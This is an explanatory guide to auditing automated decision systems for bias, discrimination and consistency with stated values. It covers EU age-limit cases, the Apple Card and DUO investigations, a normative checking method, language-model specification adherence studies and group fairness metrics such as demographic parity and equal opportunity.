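# Algorithmic Bias, Stated Values and Discrimination: How to Audit Automated Decisions

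## Bias, discrimination and stated values: three different questions

Automated decision systems are computer programs that make decisions about people, or score and rank them so that someone else can decide. Employers use them to sort job applications, banks to set credit limits, universities to predict which students will struggle, and governments to choose which benefit claims to inspect. The organisations that run them usually make public claims about fairness, such as that the system ignores race and sex or that it works equally well for everybody. An audit is a structured check of how such a system behaves. An auditor who takes the public claims seriously has three questions to answer: how far the system's outputs depart from some standard, whether that departure contradicts what the organisation has said, and whether it is illegal or unethical. When people talk about "biased algorithms",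 they treat these as one question, though the answers often differ.

A hypothetical employer receives a thousand applications for call centre jobs. A software tool screens them and forwards some to a recruiter, and nobody looks at the rest. The employer promises "an equal chance for every qualified applicant" on its careers page. That promise is a stated value, meaning anything the organisation has said, publicly or in a contract, about how its system treats people.

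### Deviation from which standard?

The philosophers Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, use "bias" in an old and neutral sense: deviation from a standard. The standard may be statistical, legal, moral or of some other kind, and the same thing can be biased by one standard and unbiased by another. Women made up 7.8 per cent of US aerospace engineers in the figures they cite, and 97 per cent of speech and language pathologists. Both professions deviate from the population at large. Whether either deviation is also a moral bias depends on how jobs ought to be distributed, which no labour statistic can settle. (History does make the engineering figure the more suspicious of the two, they add, because employers have long discriminated against women and not against men.)

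Suppose that the call centre has 600 applicants under 40 and 400 who are 40 or older, and that its tool forwards 180 of the younger group (30 per cent) and 60 of the older (15 per cent). By the standard of equal shares, the tool has a marked bias towards the young. Now suppose that 300 of the younger applicants and 100 of the older ones meet the job's requirements, and that everyone the tool forwards is among them. It then forwards 60 per cent of the qualified people in each group, so by the standard of equal treatment for the qualified, it has no bias. Both calculations are correct, and an auditor who reports only that the tool "is biased", or that it isn't, leaves out one of the two results. The second result also depends on how the job's requirements were set. If "qualified" means holding a diploma that colleges introduced fifteen years ago, the low number of qualified older applicants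 is partly a product of age.

Fazelpour and Danks (2021), in *Algorithmic bias*, add the word "systematic" to the definition and stress that bias does not depend on the code alone. In their example, the same code for predicting which students will succeed can be unbiased at one university and biased at another. Much also depends on how the university uses the predictions. If "success" means first-year grades, and minority students face extra difficulties in their first year, then using the predictions to allocate places or financial aid may put those students at a disadvantage. Using the same predictions to decide who gets extra support may benefit them. On this account, bias is a systematic deviation of a system's outputs from a named standard, in a particular use.

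An older usage makes unfairness part of the meaning of "bias". In their 1996 paper *Bias in Computer Systems*, Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum set aside the neutral statistical sense and focused on what they called bias of moral import. Stinson (2022) explains in *Fuck the Algorithm* that they treated it as another name for unfair discrimination, which meant denying people an opportunity or a good, or assigning them a bad outcome, "on grounds that are unreasonable or inappropriate". Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, still use the word this way, but insist that bias is only a possible cause of discrimination in law. Poama and Fosch-Villaronga (2025), in *AI bias*, also make every bias a problem by definition, because they define bias as departure from a *genuine* norm. They contrast this with a "functional"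 account that treats biases as useful best guesses under incomplete information.

The neutral sense of "bias" works better for an audit because an auditor can measure a deviation before anyone has agreed that it is wrong. Under Friedman and Nissenbaum's definition, the employer and the rejected applicant would have to agree on what is fair before either could use the word. The neutral sense also covers biases that people introduce on purpose. In Danks and London's example, the developers of a prediction algorithm for allocating healthcare might train it on data that reflect the population as it ought to be, accepting a statistical bias to avoid a moral one. Most readers will still hear "bias" as an accusation, and the only remedy is to name the standard being used every time. Danks and London ask for this too, and they write that the bare charge that an algorithm is biased is uninformative.

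### Where bias comes from

*Bias and Discrimination in AI* (Ferrer, van Nuenen and colleagues, 2020), a survey spanning computing, law and ethics, distinguishes three causes of bias: modelling, training and usage.

Bias in modelling comes from the developers' own choices. They may smooth or "regularise" a model, often to offset some other bias. This stops the model from fitting the accidents of a small dataset, but it also pulls the outputs away from the raw figures. The choice of inputs can also introduce bias. Danks and London, whose earlier list of five sources this one builds on, point out that a model deviates from a legal standard if it uses a variable the law forbids, and from a statistical standard if it leaves out a variable that carries information. Sometimes a variable is both forbidden and informative, so no version of the model is unbiased by every standard.

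Training is the cause of algorithmic bias that the public knows best. A system that learns from past decisions will very likely reproduce the prejudices in them, so a screening tool trained on ten years of recruiters' choices will probably favor the same kinds of candidates the recruiters did. Unrepresentative data also cause bias, even when nobody is prejudiced. In Danks and London's example, a self-driving car trained only in Pittsburgh may reflect driving conditions there accurately and still be biased for use across the United States.

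Bias in usage arises when people apply a system to a population or task it was not built for, or misread its output. An employer might use the call-centre tool to rank engineers. A recruiter might read a score of 80 as an 80 per cent chance of success, when the score only ranks applicants against each other. Poama and Fosch-Villaronga describe a related human error, automation bias, in which people defer to a system's output and overlook evidence that the system is failing.

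The threefold list underemphasizes the choice of what to predict. Fazelpour and Danks begin their account with problem specification, and Stinson does much the same. An employer who defines a good hire as someone who stays for ten years has biased the tool against people near retirement before collecting any records.

Inspecting one part of a system may not be enough to rule out discrimination. Ferrer and colleagues warn that a decision process with no bias in its own logic can still produce discriminatory outputs, because bias may enter through the training data or through use. Finding where a bias enters also does not establish who is to blame. Stinson separates the two questions, since a dataset may be skewed even though the people who gathered it behaved responsibly.

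### When a bias becomes discrimination

Discrimination is worse treatment, or a worse outcome, that is tied to a protected characteristic and that law or ethics condemns. A *protected characteristic* is an attribute, such as race, sex, age or disability, that the law forbids as a basis for certain differences in treatment. A *proxy* is an input, other than the protected characteristic itself, that carries information about it. *Direct discrimination* (in US law, disparate treatment) means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. *Indirect discrimination* (in US law, disparate impact) means applying a neutral rule that disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification, whether or not the disadvantage is intended. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) gives the example of a system that rejects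 job application letters from a disproportionate number of people of one ethnicity. The American and European legal tests differ in detail, and a bias that passes both may still be morally wrong.

Something as harmless-looking as the first letter of a surname can be a proxy for race. Using US census data from 2000, Stinson calculates that 6.8 per cent of people who identified as Asian or Pacific Islander had surnames beginning with X, Y or Z, against 0.75 per cent of white people. In the 2020/21 school year, school boards in the Toronto area sorted children into online classes alphabetically and were slow to hire enough teachers. The classes at the end of the alphabet started two weeks late, and most of the children whose names began with Z were Chinese-Canadian. Stinson compares this with a university mathematics exam with alphabetical seating, where one hall held about 80 students with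 Z surnames, all but one of them Asian. That hall had the same lighting and desks as the others, and nobody in it lost anything. The rule and the skew were similar in both cases, but only the schoolchildren went without a good that others received, and Stinson sees an arguable case of racial discrimination only there.

Ferrer and colleagues argue that bias is not wrong in itself, because a system that found no differences between cases could not classify anything. Whether a biased output discriminates depends on the task and the context in which the system is used. They give the example of an algorithm that favours young people in hiring. On their view, this counts as discrimination against older people only if the context does not justify hiring more young people. Counting the young and old people hired therefore cannot settle the question. They complain that technical researchers tend either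 to treat "bias" and "discrimination" as synonyms or to measure bias without asking whether it is discriminatory.

European courts have ruled on cases very close to this example. Frankfurt's fire service refused to consider a Mr Wolf because he was over its recruitment age limit of 30, and the Court of Justice of the European Union accepted the limit as a genuine occupational requirement, as the law firm Thompsons recounts in *Wolf v Stadt Frankfurt am Main*. The Spanish city of Oviedo relied on that ruling to defend the same limit for its local police, but lost. In *Judgment in Case C-416/13 Vital Pérez v Ayuntamiento de Oviedo* (2014), the court found nothing to show that the fitness the job required was inevitably related to age. Applicants already had to pass demanding physical tests, which were a less restrictive way to ensure that recruits were fit. In a later case about the police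 of the Basque Country, the court accepted that physical capacity could be a genuine requirement, and explained that this force's duties differed from those of local police.

The same age limit was lawful for firefighters and unlawful for local police, which strongly supports the view that context decides. But context cannot simply mean the employer's account of its needs. Oviedo cited operational readiness, training time and years of service before retirement, and the judges found no evidence that the limit was necessary for any of them. Context also matters more for some kinds of discrimination than for others. In EU law, as Grazioso and colleagues note, direct discrimination is allowed only under exceptions that legislation expressly provides, while an employer may defend a neutral rule by showing a legitimate aim and appropriate, necessary means. The ratio of young to old hires does not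 prove discrimination, but it is more useful than Ferrer and colleagues' argument might suggest, because it can be enough to require the employer to explain the difference.

### Kept promises, broken promises

If bias and discrimination can come apart, so can discrimination and a broken promise. All four combinations occur, or easily could.

In November 2019 customers complained that Goldman Sachs, the bank behind the Apple Card, had given women far lower credit limits than their husbands. The bank replied that it did not make decisions based on factors like gender. The New York State Department of Financial Services analysed data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants and found no evidence of unlawful discrimination, whether intentional or by effect (*Report on Apple Card Investigation*, 2021). Women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. Spouses who shared their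 finances often had different credit histories, for instance because only one of them was named on the mortgage. Because the finding concerns people with similar credit records, women could still receive less credit on average. The department noted that women in the United States still generally qualify for less credit than white men, and at higher cost.

The Dutch student finance agency, DUO, used a system to choose which students to check for abuse of a grant for those living away from their parents. A student's background was not a criterion, so it would have been literally true to say that DUO did not select by background. But DUO treated a short distance to the parents' home as suspicious, and that distance is usually shorter for students with a migration background. The minister accepted that there had been discrimination and apologised, as NL Times reported in *Dutch education agency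 indirectly discriminated against students with diverse background* (2024). According to DataGuidance, the Dutch data protection authority found that DUO had based its risk factors, which also included age and type of education, on "experience and common sense" without objective justification. DUO selected and checked about 21,500 students between 2013 and 2022.

Street Bump, a smartphone app that Stinson discusses, went wrong in the opposite way. It was meant to help allocate road repairs more fairly by detecting jolts during car journeys and reporting their location, but it failed because wealthier neighbourhoods had more smartphones. Wealth is not a protected characteristic in most discrimination statutes, so a skew towards rich districts is not in itself unlawful. This is the least secure of the four verdicts, because someone could argue indirect discrimination where wealth correlates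 with race. Amnesty International's *Netherlands*, a briefing on the DUO system, also counts socio-economic status among the grounds on which DUO discriminated.

A case against the tutoring company iTutor illustrates the remaining combination. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission alleged that the company's recruiting software automatically rejected women over 55 and men over 60. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025) analyses the case as one of fifteen enforcement actions. It ended in a settlement, so the charge remains an allegation. If the call-centre employer ran such a filter, it would automatically reject qualified older applicants despite promising them an equal chance.

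| | Not shown to be unlawful discrimination | Discriminatory |
|---|---|---|
| **Consistent with the stated value** | Apple Card: the bank said it did not decide by gender, and the regulator found no violation | DUO: background was not a criterion, yet the criteria singled out students with a migration background |
| **Inconsistent with the stated value** | Street Bump: fairer road repair was the aim, but the data favoured wealthier districts | An age filter like the one alleged at iTutor, run by an employer that promises an equal chance |

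An auditor who answers only one of the two questions will therefore get some of these systems wrong. The two questions also require different evidence. To check the call centre's promise, the auditor needs to know who was qualified and what happened to them. To judge discrimination, the auditor must also ask whether the requirements shut out older people, whether the job needs those requirements, and whether another way of choosing would work as well. The figure of 60 per cent in each age group is enough to check the promise but is little help in judging discrimination.

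The remedies differ as well. Suppose the tool discards every application saved in an unusual file format, and people of all ages and backgrounds are equally likely to use that format. The tool rejects qualified applicants and breaks the promise on the employer's careers page, but no protected group fares worse than others. The employer can repair the tool or stop making the promise. If the tool discriminates against older applicants, withdrawing the promise would not end the discrimination.

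## Turning a value statement into rules that can be tested

Nobody can check the call centre's promise of "an equal chance for every qualified applicant" against data without first deciding who is qualified, what counts as a chance, and how big a difference between groups is tolerable. These decisions turn the stated value into a *norm*, a rule specific enough for data to reveal a breach. An auditor who makes them without telling anyone may test a promise that the employer never made.

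### Collecting and sorting the claims

The auditor starts by gathering everything the organisation has said about how its system treats people, including on its careers page and in its equal opportunities policy and privacy notice. If the employer bought the tool, the auditor also checks the vendor's product pages, contract and technical documentation, which may contain stronger claims than the employer's own site. For each claim, the auditor copies the exact words and notes who made it, when, and about which version of the system. A vendor's "bias-free" label is not the employer's promise unless the employer repeats it, and a claim made before the last software update may not describe the current tool.

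It then helps to sort the claims by the evidence that would disprove them. "We do not use race" is a claim about inputs, so a list of the system's inputs can refute it. Such claims are easy to check but commit the organisation to little, as the Dutch student finance agency's case showed. The auditor should therefore ask whether the organisation means its claim to cover proxies.

"Everyone has an equal chance" is a claim about outcomes. To check it, an auditor needs a record of decisions and some way of knowing which group each person belongs to. "Works equally well for all" is a claim about accuracy, so the auditor must also know the right answer in each case. That is often impossible for people the system turned down, since nobody learns how a rejected applicant would have done the job.

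Auditors need logs and interviews to test claims about process, such as "a human reviews every refusal". A single unreviewed refusal disproves that claim. A recruiter who approves 400 refusals in an hour arguably complies with its wording, so the rule should define what counts as a review.

Some claims are too vague for an audit to contradict. *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (Mökander and Floridi, 2022) reproduces two examples from the drug company AstraZeneca's principles for data and AI. One reads "We endeavour to use robust, inclusive datasets", which almost any effort would satisfy. In the other, the company asserts outright that it treats people and communities "fairly and equitably", including in how its systems distribute outcomes, but it names no standard of fairness. An auditor can ask the company to name one or record the claim as untestable, but it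 would be unfair to apply the auditor's own standard and then find the company in breach of it.

A single sentence can also make several kinds of claim. The call centre's promise is about outcomes, but the word "qualified" makes it a claim about accuracy too, because the auditor has to know who really was qualified.

### Stated principles as the yardstick

Auditing an organisation against its own principles is an established practice called ethics-based auditing. *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (Mökander, Morley and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a structured process for assessing whether an entity's past or present behaviour is consistent with relevant principles or norms. The organisation may adopt an outside code or write its own. The audit concerns what the organisation ought to do beyond complying with the law.

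They distinguish three approaches that an audit can combine. A functionality audit examines the rationale behind a system's decisions, a code audit reviews its source code, and an impact audit examines the effects of its outputs. For the call centre, a code audit could settle a claim about inputs, but settling a claim about equal chances would require an impact audit.

The existing frameworks that Mökander and colleagues reviewed follow roughly the same eight steps:

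1. Describe the system's purpose.
2. Define the standards or verifiable criteria for judging it.
3. Disclose the process, including the data used and the parties involved.
4. Assess the system's impact on individuals, communities and the environment.
5. Evaluate whether the benefits and mitigated risks justify using it.
6. Determine how reliable, safe and transparent it is.
7. Document the results.
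8. Repeat the evaluation periodically.

Most of the difficulty is in step 2. If the criteria are loose, the remaining steps can go perfectly and still establish very little.

An organisation that chooses its own standard can choose one that is easy to meet. Mökander and colleagues warn of "ethics shopping", picking principles to justify what one already does, and "bluewashing", making unsubstantiated claims to look more ethical. They would let the organisation choose its definition of fairness, provided it publicly announces and justifies the choice.

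AstraZeneca's experience suggests that this is harder than it sounds. The company published its principles in November 2020, wrote a compliance document to make them more concrete, and underwent an audit with an outside party a year later. Mökander and Floridi observed the company for twelve months and found that its main difficulties were managerial, such as agreeing common standards across independent business areas and deciding what the audit should cover. The two vague statements quoted above come from the company's attempt to put its principles into practice. Such wording can be enough for an audit of organisational practices, the kind AstraZeneca commissioned, but a comparison of outcomes between groups needs more precise wording.

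Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, give a fuller account of the paperwork. Most of them worked at Google, and they designed their framework for a company's own auditors to use before a product launches. They illustrate it with an invented firm that wants its photo booths to take a picture when the customer smiles. The framework has five stages, and each leaves documents behind:

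| Stage | What happens | Main documents |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Auditors confirm the principles that apply and the intended use | Statement of principles, ethical review, social impact assessment |
| Mapping | Auditors identify the people involved, interview them, and begin listing foreseeable failures | Stakeholder map, interview findings, first failure analysis |
| Artifact collection | Auditors check that the development records exist | Checklist, model cards (how a model performs and for whom), datasheets (where its data came from) |
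| Testing | Auditors try to make the system fail | Test results, chart of risks by likelihood and severity |
| Reflection | Auditors compare the results with the principles from the scoping stage | Plan for fixing problems, design history, summary report |

In the photo booth example, the datasheet shows that about 78 per cent of the people in the training images are 45 or younger. Tests then show that the detector works less well for some underrepresented groups, which puts the firm's principle of "justice, fairness and non-discrimination" at risk. The firm could retrain the model on more varied pictures, or let customers choose whether to use the smile trigger.

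Raji and colleagues ask how close to parity a classifier must come, but they don't say how much worse the detector would have to be before it broke the principle. They suggest that the field could develop thresholds like those in safety engineering, where engineers agree in advance on a tolerable level of risk. They also acknowledge that internal auditors share an interest with the organisation they audit. Outside auditors are more independent but usually can't see the training data or earlier versions of the model.

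### Prohibitions, permissions and a number

Criado, Ferrer and Such (2020), in *A Normative approach to Attest Digital Discrimination*, do put a number on the tolerable difference. They wanted people without technical training, such as officials buying software for a public body, to be able to check a system for potential discrimination. Their method describes a system by its input features *I*, a set of protected attributes (each written *Pᵢ*) and an output *O*. It needs a dataset of past decisions, and it generates three kinds of prohibition, marked **F** for "forbidden":

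- Explicit discrimination: **F**(*Pᵢ* ∈ *I*). A protected attribute must not be among the inputs.
- Implicit discrimination: **F**(*Pᵢ* is a function of *I*). The inputs must not give a protected attribute away.
- Indirect discrimination: **F**(*Pᵢ*↓ᵖₒ). No group *p* may be much less likely than another to receive outcome *o*.

The arrow in the last rule is shorthand for an inequality:

Pr(*O* = *o* | *Pᵢ* = *p*) < *x* × max Pr(*O* = *o* | *Pᵢ* = *p′*)

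The left side is the probability that a member of group *p* receives the outcome. The maximum on the right is the same probability for whichever group *p′* is most likely to receive it. The constant *x*, between 0 and 1, sets how much disproportion the user will allow. Setting it to 0.8 gives the US four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that a selection rate below 80 per cent of the highest group's rate warrants scrutiny. The call centre's tool forwards 15 per cent of older applicants and 30 per cent of younger ones. Since 15 is less than 0.8 × 30 = 24, the tool breaks the norm.

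The user can then declare exceptions, written with a bold **P** for "permitted". A school may consider religion when hiring a religion teacher. A fire service may use fitness tests even though strength correlates with gender. The user can also permit a worse outcome for a group if they accept the reason for it. Criado and colleagues mention women who drive for Uber, who earn less on average than men because of factors such as experience and the time and place of their rides. Permitting an attribute as an input also permits inputs that reveal it, but never a worse outcome for the group. An employer could therefore consider gender to recruit more women without being permitted to disadvantage anyone because of it.

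The algorithm generates every norm, sets aside those with exceptions and tests the rest. It first records an explicit or implicit violation as "inconsequential". If the indirect norm for the same attribute also fails, the violation becomes "consequential", because the attribute appears to affect who gets what. The final report lists the violations, the exceptions and the value of *x*, so that readers can see what the user assumed.

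In a small example from Criado and colleagues, a lender classifies people as high or low credit risks from their age, job and salary, and the protected attributes are gender and age. With six age bands, this produces twenty norms: two explicit, two implicit and sixteen indirect. Criado and colleagues then permit the lender to use age, age to affect the result, and salary to correlate with gender, because salary is relevant to the ability to repay. The two age permissions alone disable fourteen of the twenty norms.

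They also ran the algorithm on two datasets common in fairness research, setting *x* at 0.8 and counting only statistically significant differences. To detect implicit discrimination, they used normalised mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another on a scale from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). They treated 0.6 or more as a strong correlation.

The Adult dataset covers 48,842 people and records whether each earns more than $50,000 a year. When age was declared an acceptable ground, the algorithm found that women, Black people and people from Nicaragua, among others, were disproportionately unlikely to have the high-income label. It also listed a violation for married people, who were disproportionately unlikely to have the low-income label. This is an advantage, but the method lists it because it checks every outcome, whether or not people want it. In the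 German credit dataset, which covers 1,000 borrowers, the only violation the algorithm found was that foreign workers were less likely to count as good credit risks. Criado and colleagues report no implicit violations in either dataset.

### A mislabelled column, and two deeper problems

The German result almost certainly identifies the wrong group. According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), the codes for "foreign worker" are reversed in the popular release of the dataset, which Criado and colleagues used. As released, the codes imply that fewer than 5 per cent of the borrowers at a bank in southern Germany were German. With the codes corrected, the violation concerns the German majority.

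The documentation for the corrected version, the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), reveals three more problems. The "credit risk" column records whether borrowers kept to their contracts, not any decision by the bank. The sample deliberately overrepresents bad credits by a wide margin, which distorts the rates that the four-fifths test compares. A single code covers both single men and women who are not single, so we can't recover a borrower's sex or conclude anything from the absence of a violation for sex. None of these is a flaw in the algorithm, but the non-technical users for whom Criado and colleagues designed it would have had no warning of them.

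The method's own weaknesses are harder to fix. One is that the user supplies the exceptions. Criado and colleagues justify using age in lending on the grounds that it is common practice and that people become less likely to repay as they grow older, but the algorithm does not check these claims. Oviedo could have entered its unlawful age limit for police recruits as an exception and received a report showing no violation. Listing the exceptions in the report is a safeguard, since critics can at least see them. But the notation has no place for reasons, and an auditor should refuse any exception that lacks a reason, supporting evidence or the name of whoever approved it.

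The other weakness is the use of correlation in place of a legal concept. Criado and colleagues classify a policy of rejecting anyone with a recent career break as implicit *direct* discrimination against women with young children. That description fits an employer who adopted the policy to keep mothers out. If the employer simply wanted recent experience, the same policy would usually be indirect discrimination, even though the correlation in the data would be the same.

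The threshold of 0.6 is also very high. Suppose the call centre's tool uses a diploma as an input, and 300 of the 600 younger applicants have it but only 100 of the 400 older ones do. Older applicants are half as likely to hold the diploma, yet the normalised mutual information between diploma and age group is only about 0.05. With two groups of equal size, a yes-or-no input would have to match the protected attribute about 92 per cent of the time to reach 0.6. The indirect norm would still detect the unequal result, but the report would not identify the diploma as the cause.

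"Inconsequential" is a risky label too. A tool might deduct points for age when it screens for one job and add them for another, so that the overall rates are equal. An applicant who lost a job because of the deduction was still rejected because of age. Criado and colleagues partly anticipate this, and advise users to examine inconsequential violations as possible signs of bad practice.

### Testing AI developers against their own documents

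Developers of large language models have begun to publish long statements of how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec the company's "formal framework for model behavior". Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out the character and conduct the company wants from its Claude models, and contrasts giving a model clear rules with cultivating its judgment. Researchers have started to test these stated values much as an auditor would test those on a careers page.

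*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) divided documents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google into 118 statements. It used a language model to write prompts testing each statement, kept 20 per statement, and gave the resulting 2,360 prompts to 16 models. Language models then judged whether each reply adhered to the statement. The main comparison uses a company's own model as both subject and judge, because a developer's model should at least satisfy the developer's rules by its own assessment. Anthropic scored 0.816, OpenAI 0.759 and Google 0.64, where 1 means perfect adherence.

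Google's low score was based on a set of rules for Sparrow, an earlier research system. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Chan thinks it is unclear whether those rules still apply to Google DeepMind's models. If they don't, the score may measure adherence to rules the company no longer claimed to follow.

The wording of a rule can also produce a misleading verdict. Under one OpenAI statement, the model should help prevent imminent harm, but also disclaim expertise and give only generic advice. Several models gave instructions for performing CPR on someone who needed it, and the judges marked them non-compliant. Ahmed and colleagues blame the statement's wording, which the judges applied too narrowly.

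OpenAI has since published its own test, described in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026). It uses 596 prompts to cover 225 specific points in the Model Spec, each prompt with a short note on what compliance would look like. GPT-5 Thinking graded each reply five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and only a median of 6 or 7 counted as compliant. Compliance rose from 72 per cent for GPT-4o to 89 per cent for GPT-5 Thinking, while the later GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 87 per cent. Guo and Wolfe caution that the prompts are simple, everyday ones and that the scores give every point equal weight.

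*BMMS* (Rhodes and Singer, 2026) extracted 1,003 obligations from eleven documents, including regulations and the specifications that OpenAI and Anthropic wrote for their models. A panel of three language models accepted 489 of them as rules that an AI system could keep or break in a single reply or action. The prompts for each rule ranged from a direct request to adversarial pressure. GPT-4o failed 36.2 per cent of the prompts based on OpenAI's most strictly worded rules. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed none of those based on the strictest rules in Anthropic's constitution, and a larger Claude model failed 3.4 per cent. Ahmed and colleagues had published a study measuring leading models against their own developers' specifications the year before, although Rhodes and Singer believe theirs is the first.

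These figures do not show that Anthropic keeps its promises ten times better than OpenAI. The two Claude models failed about 19 per cent of the prompts based on OpenAI's strictest rules, so OpenAI's document appears to be harder to obey. OpenAI also published that version of the document sixteen months after it released the GPT-4o model under test. The judge was also a Claude model. When Rhodes and Singer had models from two other companies re-mark a sample of the replies, GPT-4o's failure rate moved from 35.0 per cent to 22.5 with one judge and 42.5 with the other. The ranking of the models hardly changed, which is reassuring for a buyer choosing between them. It is less reassuring for an auditor, who needs the actual failure rate to say whether a company kept its word.

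Rhodes and Singer also found that their software tended to drop qualifications when it extracted a rule, so models had to meet a stricter rule than the one in the document. Human auditors can easily make the same mistake, for instance by turning "every qualified applicant" into "every applicant".

Even if a model closely follows its developer's document, an auditor can infer little from that about an employer that builds a screening tool on the model. Chan notes that companies that build on a model can change its behaviour considerably through their own instructions or further training, and that their own statements may be more useful to the public. Chan also warns that pressure to prove adherence could lead developers to make their statements vaguer or leave out the difficult ones. An employer has the same temptation when it knows an auditor is checking the values stated on its careers page.

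### Three readings of one promise

At least three norms could plausibly express the call centre's promise. Those that need a tolerance use 0.8, though the employer never mentioned one and could reasonably be held to a stricter figure.

| Reading | Norm | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Equal chances for both age groups | The share of older applicants whom the tool forwards is at least 0.8 of the share of younger ones | 15% against 30%, a ratio of 0.5: broken |
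| Equal chances for qualified people in both age groups | The same comparison, among qualified applicants only | 60% against 60%, a ratio of 1: kept |
| An equal chance for each qualified person | Changing a detail that has no bearing on the job does not change a qualified applicant's chance | Unknown until someone resubmits altered applications |

The standard form of Criado and colleagues' indirect norm compares all older applicants with all younger ones. This is a reasonable test for possible discrimination, but it fits this promise poorly because the promise covers only qualified people. Comparing only qualified applicants fits better, although the careers page says "every" applicant and does not mention age groups. This comparison resembles a variant in their appendix that considers the true answer as well as the decision.

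The individual reading is closest to the wording of the value statement, and it is the only one that would catch a tool that discards unusual file formats. Taken literally, though, it would require a lottery, because the tool forwards 240 of the 400 qualified applicants and each of them should have had the same 60 per cent chance. The employer probably meant to let the tool prefer better-qualified applicants. That is a sensible exception, but the employer has to state it and name the criteria.

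The verdict also depends on how the employer defines "qualified". Suppose the employer replaced the diploma with a skills test, and 200 of the older applicants qualified instead of 100. The 60 whom the tool forwarded would then be 30 per cent of the qualified older group. If nothing changed for the younger applicants, the ratio would fall from 1 to 0.5, and the employer would have broken a norm that it had appeared to keep. The auditor should get the employer to agree in writing to the norm, the tolerance, the exceptions and the definition of "qualified" before anyone analyses the data, because once the results are in, the employer will know which version of the rule it passes.

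## Which fairness metric captures which harm

The call centre's tool met one version of the employer's promise but not the other because the two versions concern different harms. Comparing all older applicants with all younger ones measures exclusion from the job, while comparing only the qualified ones measures wrongful refusal. Both comparisons are *fairness metrics*, formulas that compare a system's decisions or errors across groups or individuals. Researchers have proposed dozens of them, and an auditor who starts from the formulas can easily pick one that has little to do with the promise. It is better to ask first who could be hurt and how.

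Suppose another employer's tool screens 1,000 applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B, and the employer's records show who was qualified.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qualified | 500 | 300 |
| Qualified and selected | 400 | 240 |
| Unqualified and selected | 100 | 140 |
| Selection rate (selected ÷ applicants) | 50% | 38% |
| True positive rate (qualified and selected ÷ qualified) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
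| False positive rate (unqualified and selected ÷ unqualified) | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Precision (qualified and selected ÷ selected) | 0.80 | 0.63 |

The *base rate*, the share of a group that is truly qualified, is 50 per cent in group A and 30 per cent in group B. In the formulas below, *G* is a person's group, *Ŷ* is the tool's decision (1 for selected, 0 for refused) and *Y* is the recorded outcome (1 for qualified, 0 for unqualified). The vertical bar means "among people with".

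### Shut out of an opportunity

The selection rate shows whether a group gets less of something good. *Demographic parity*, also called statistical parity, requires the rate to be the same in every group:

Pr(*Ŷ* = 1 | *G* = A) = Pr(*Ŷ* = 1 | *G* = B)

In the example, the *impact ratio* (a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate) is 38 ÷ 50 = 0.76, just under the four-fifths rule's 0.8. The auditor should also report the difference in percentage points, because selection rates of 2 and 1 per cent are only one point apart even though people in one group are twice as likely to be chosen. If the system outputs probabilities instead of decisions, the auditor can compare each group's average probability, as *mFARM* (2025) does for clinical tools.

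Demographic parity needs no record of who was qualified. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2023) explains that anyone who chooses this metric therefore assumes that the recorded outcome should not decide who deserves the benefit, either because the record is unreliable or because it reflects an injustice that should not be repeated.

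The metric also does not depend on which members of a group the tool selects. The employer could reach parity by adding 120 unqualified people from group B. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) points out that something like this can happen without malice when developers have little or no data on a group. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) describes a malicious version, in which an organisation picks unqualified members of a minority so that their failure will justify rejecting the group later.

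Alternatively, the employer could reject 120 people from group A it had meant to select. The rates would then match, but nobody in group B would be better off. Some fairness software works this way, according to Weerts and colleagues, although EU case law generally requires employers to extend the advantage to the group that lacks it.

*Conditional demographic parity* compares selection rates only among people who share some legitimate characteristic *C*:

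Pr(*Ŷ* = 1 | *C* = *c*, *G* = A) = Pr(*Ŷ* = 1 | *C* = *c*, *G* = B), for every value *c*

A university might compare men and women within each degree programme, because some programmes are harder to get into than others. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020) recommends publishing such statistics to help courts judge automated decisions. But the result depends heavily on the choice of *C*. If the call centre compared only applicants with the recent diploma, the gap between age groups could vanish, because the diploma requirement had already excluded most older people. Grazioso and colleagues warn that conditioning on a proxy can mask a disparity in this way.

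They also object to reducing decisions to two classes. A bank that lends to 60 per cent of each group satisfies demographic parity even if it puts most of one group's borrowers in its most expensive loan tier.

### A qualified person refused, an innocent person burdened

A selection rate counts every refusal alike, but a qualified applicant has a stronger complaint about being refused than an unqualified one. The true positive rate is the share of qualified people whom the tool selects, and Hardt and colleagues call it *equal opportunity* when this rate is the same in each group:

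Pr(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = 1, *G* = A) = Pr(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = 1, *G* = B)

The tool in the example meets this standard, since it selects 80 per cent of the qualified people in both groups.

Hardt and colleagues tried the metric on 301,536 US credit scores from 2003. They treated people as creditworthy if they did not fall 90 days behind on any debt over the next 18 to 24 months. With one cut-off score for everybody, creditworthy black people were much less likely to qualify for a loan than creditworthy white or Asian people. A lender using that cut-off could truthfully say that it ignored race. Under demographic parity, creditworthy black people were more likely to qualify than other creditworthy people.

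The lender's profit depended on the choice of metric. A single cut-off earned 99.3 per cent of the maximum profit, equal opportunity 92.8 per cent and demographic parity 69.8 per cent. Hardt and colleagues think it is right that the lender bears the cost of equal opportunity, rather than the people about whom it makes poor predictions, because the lender can invest in better ones.

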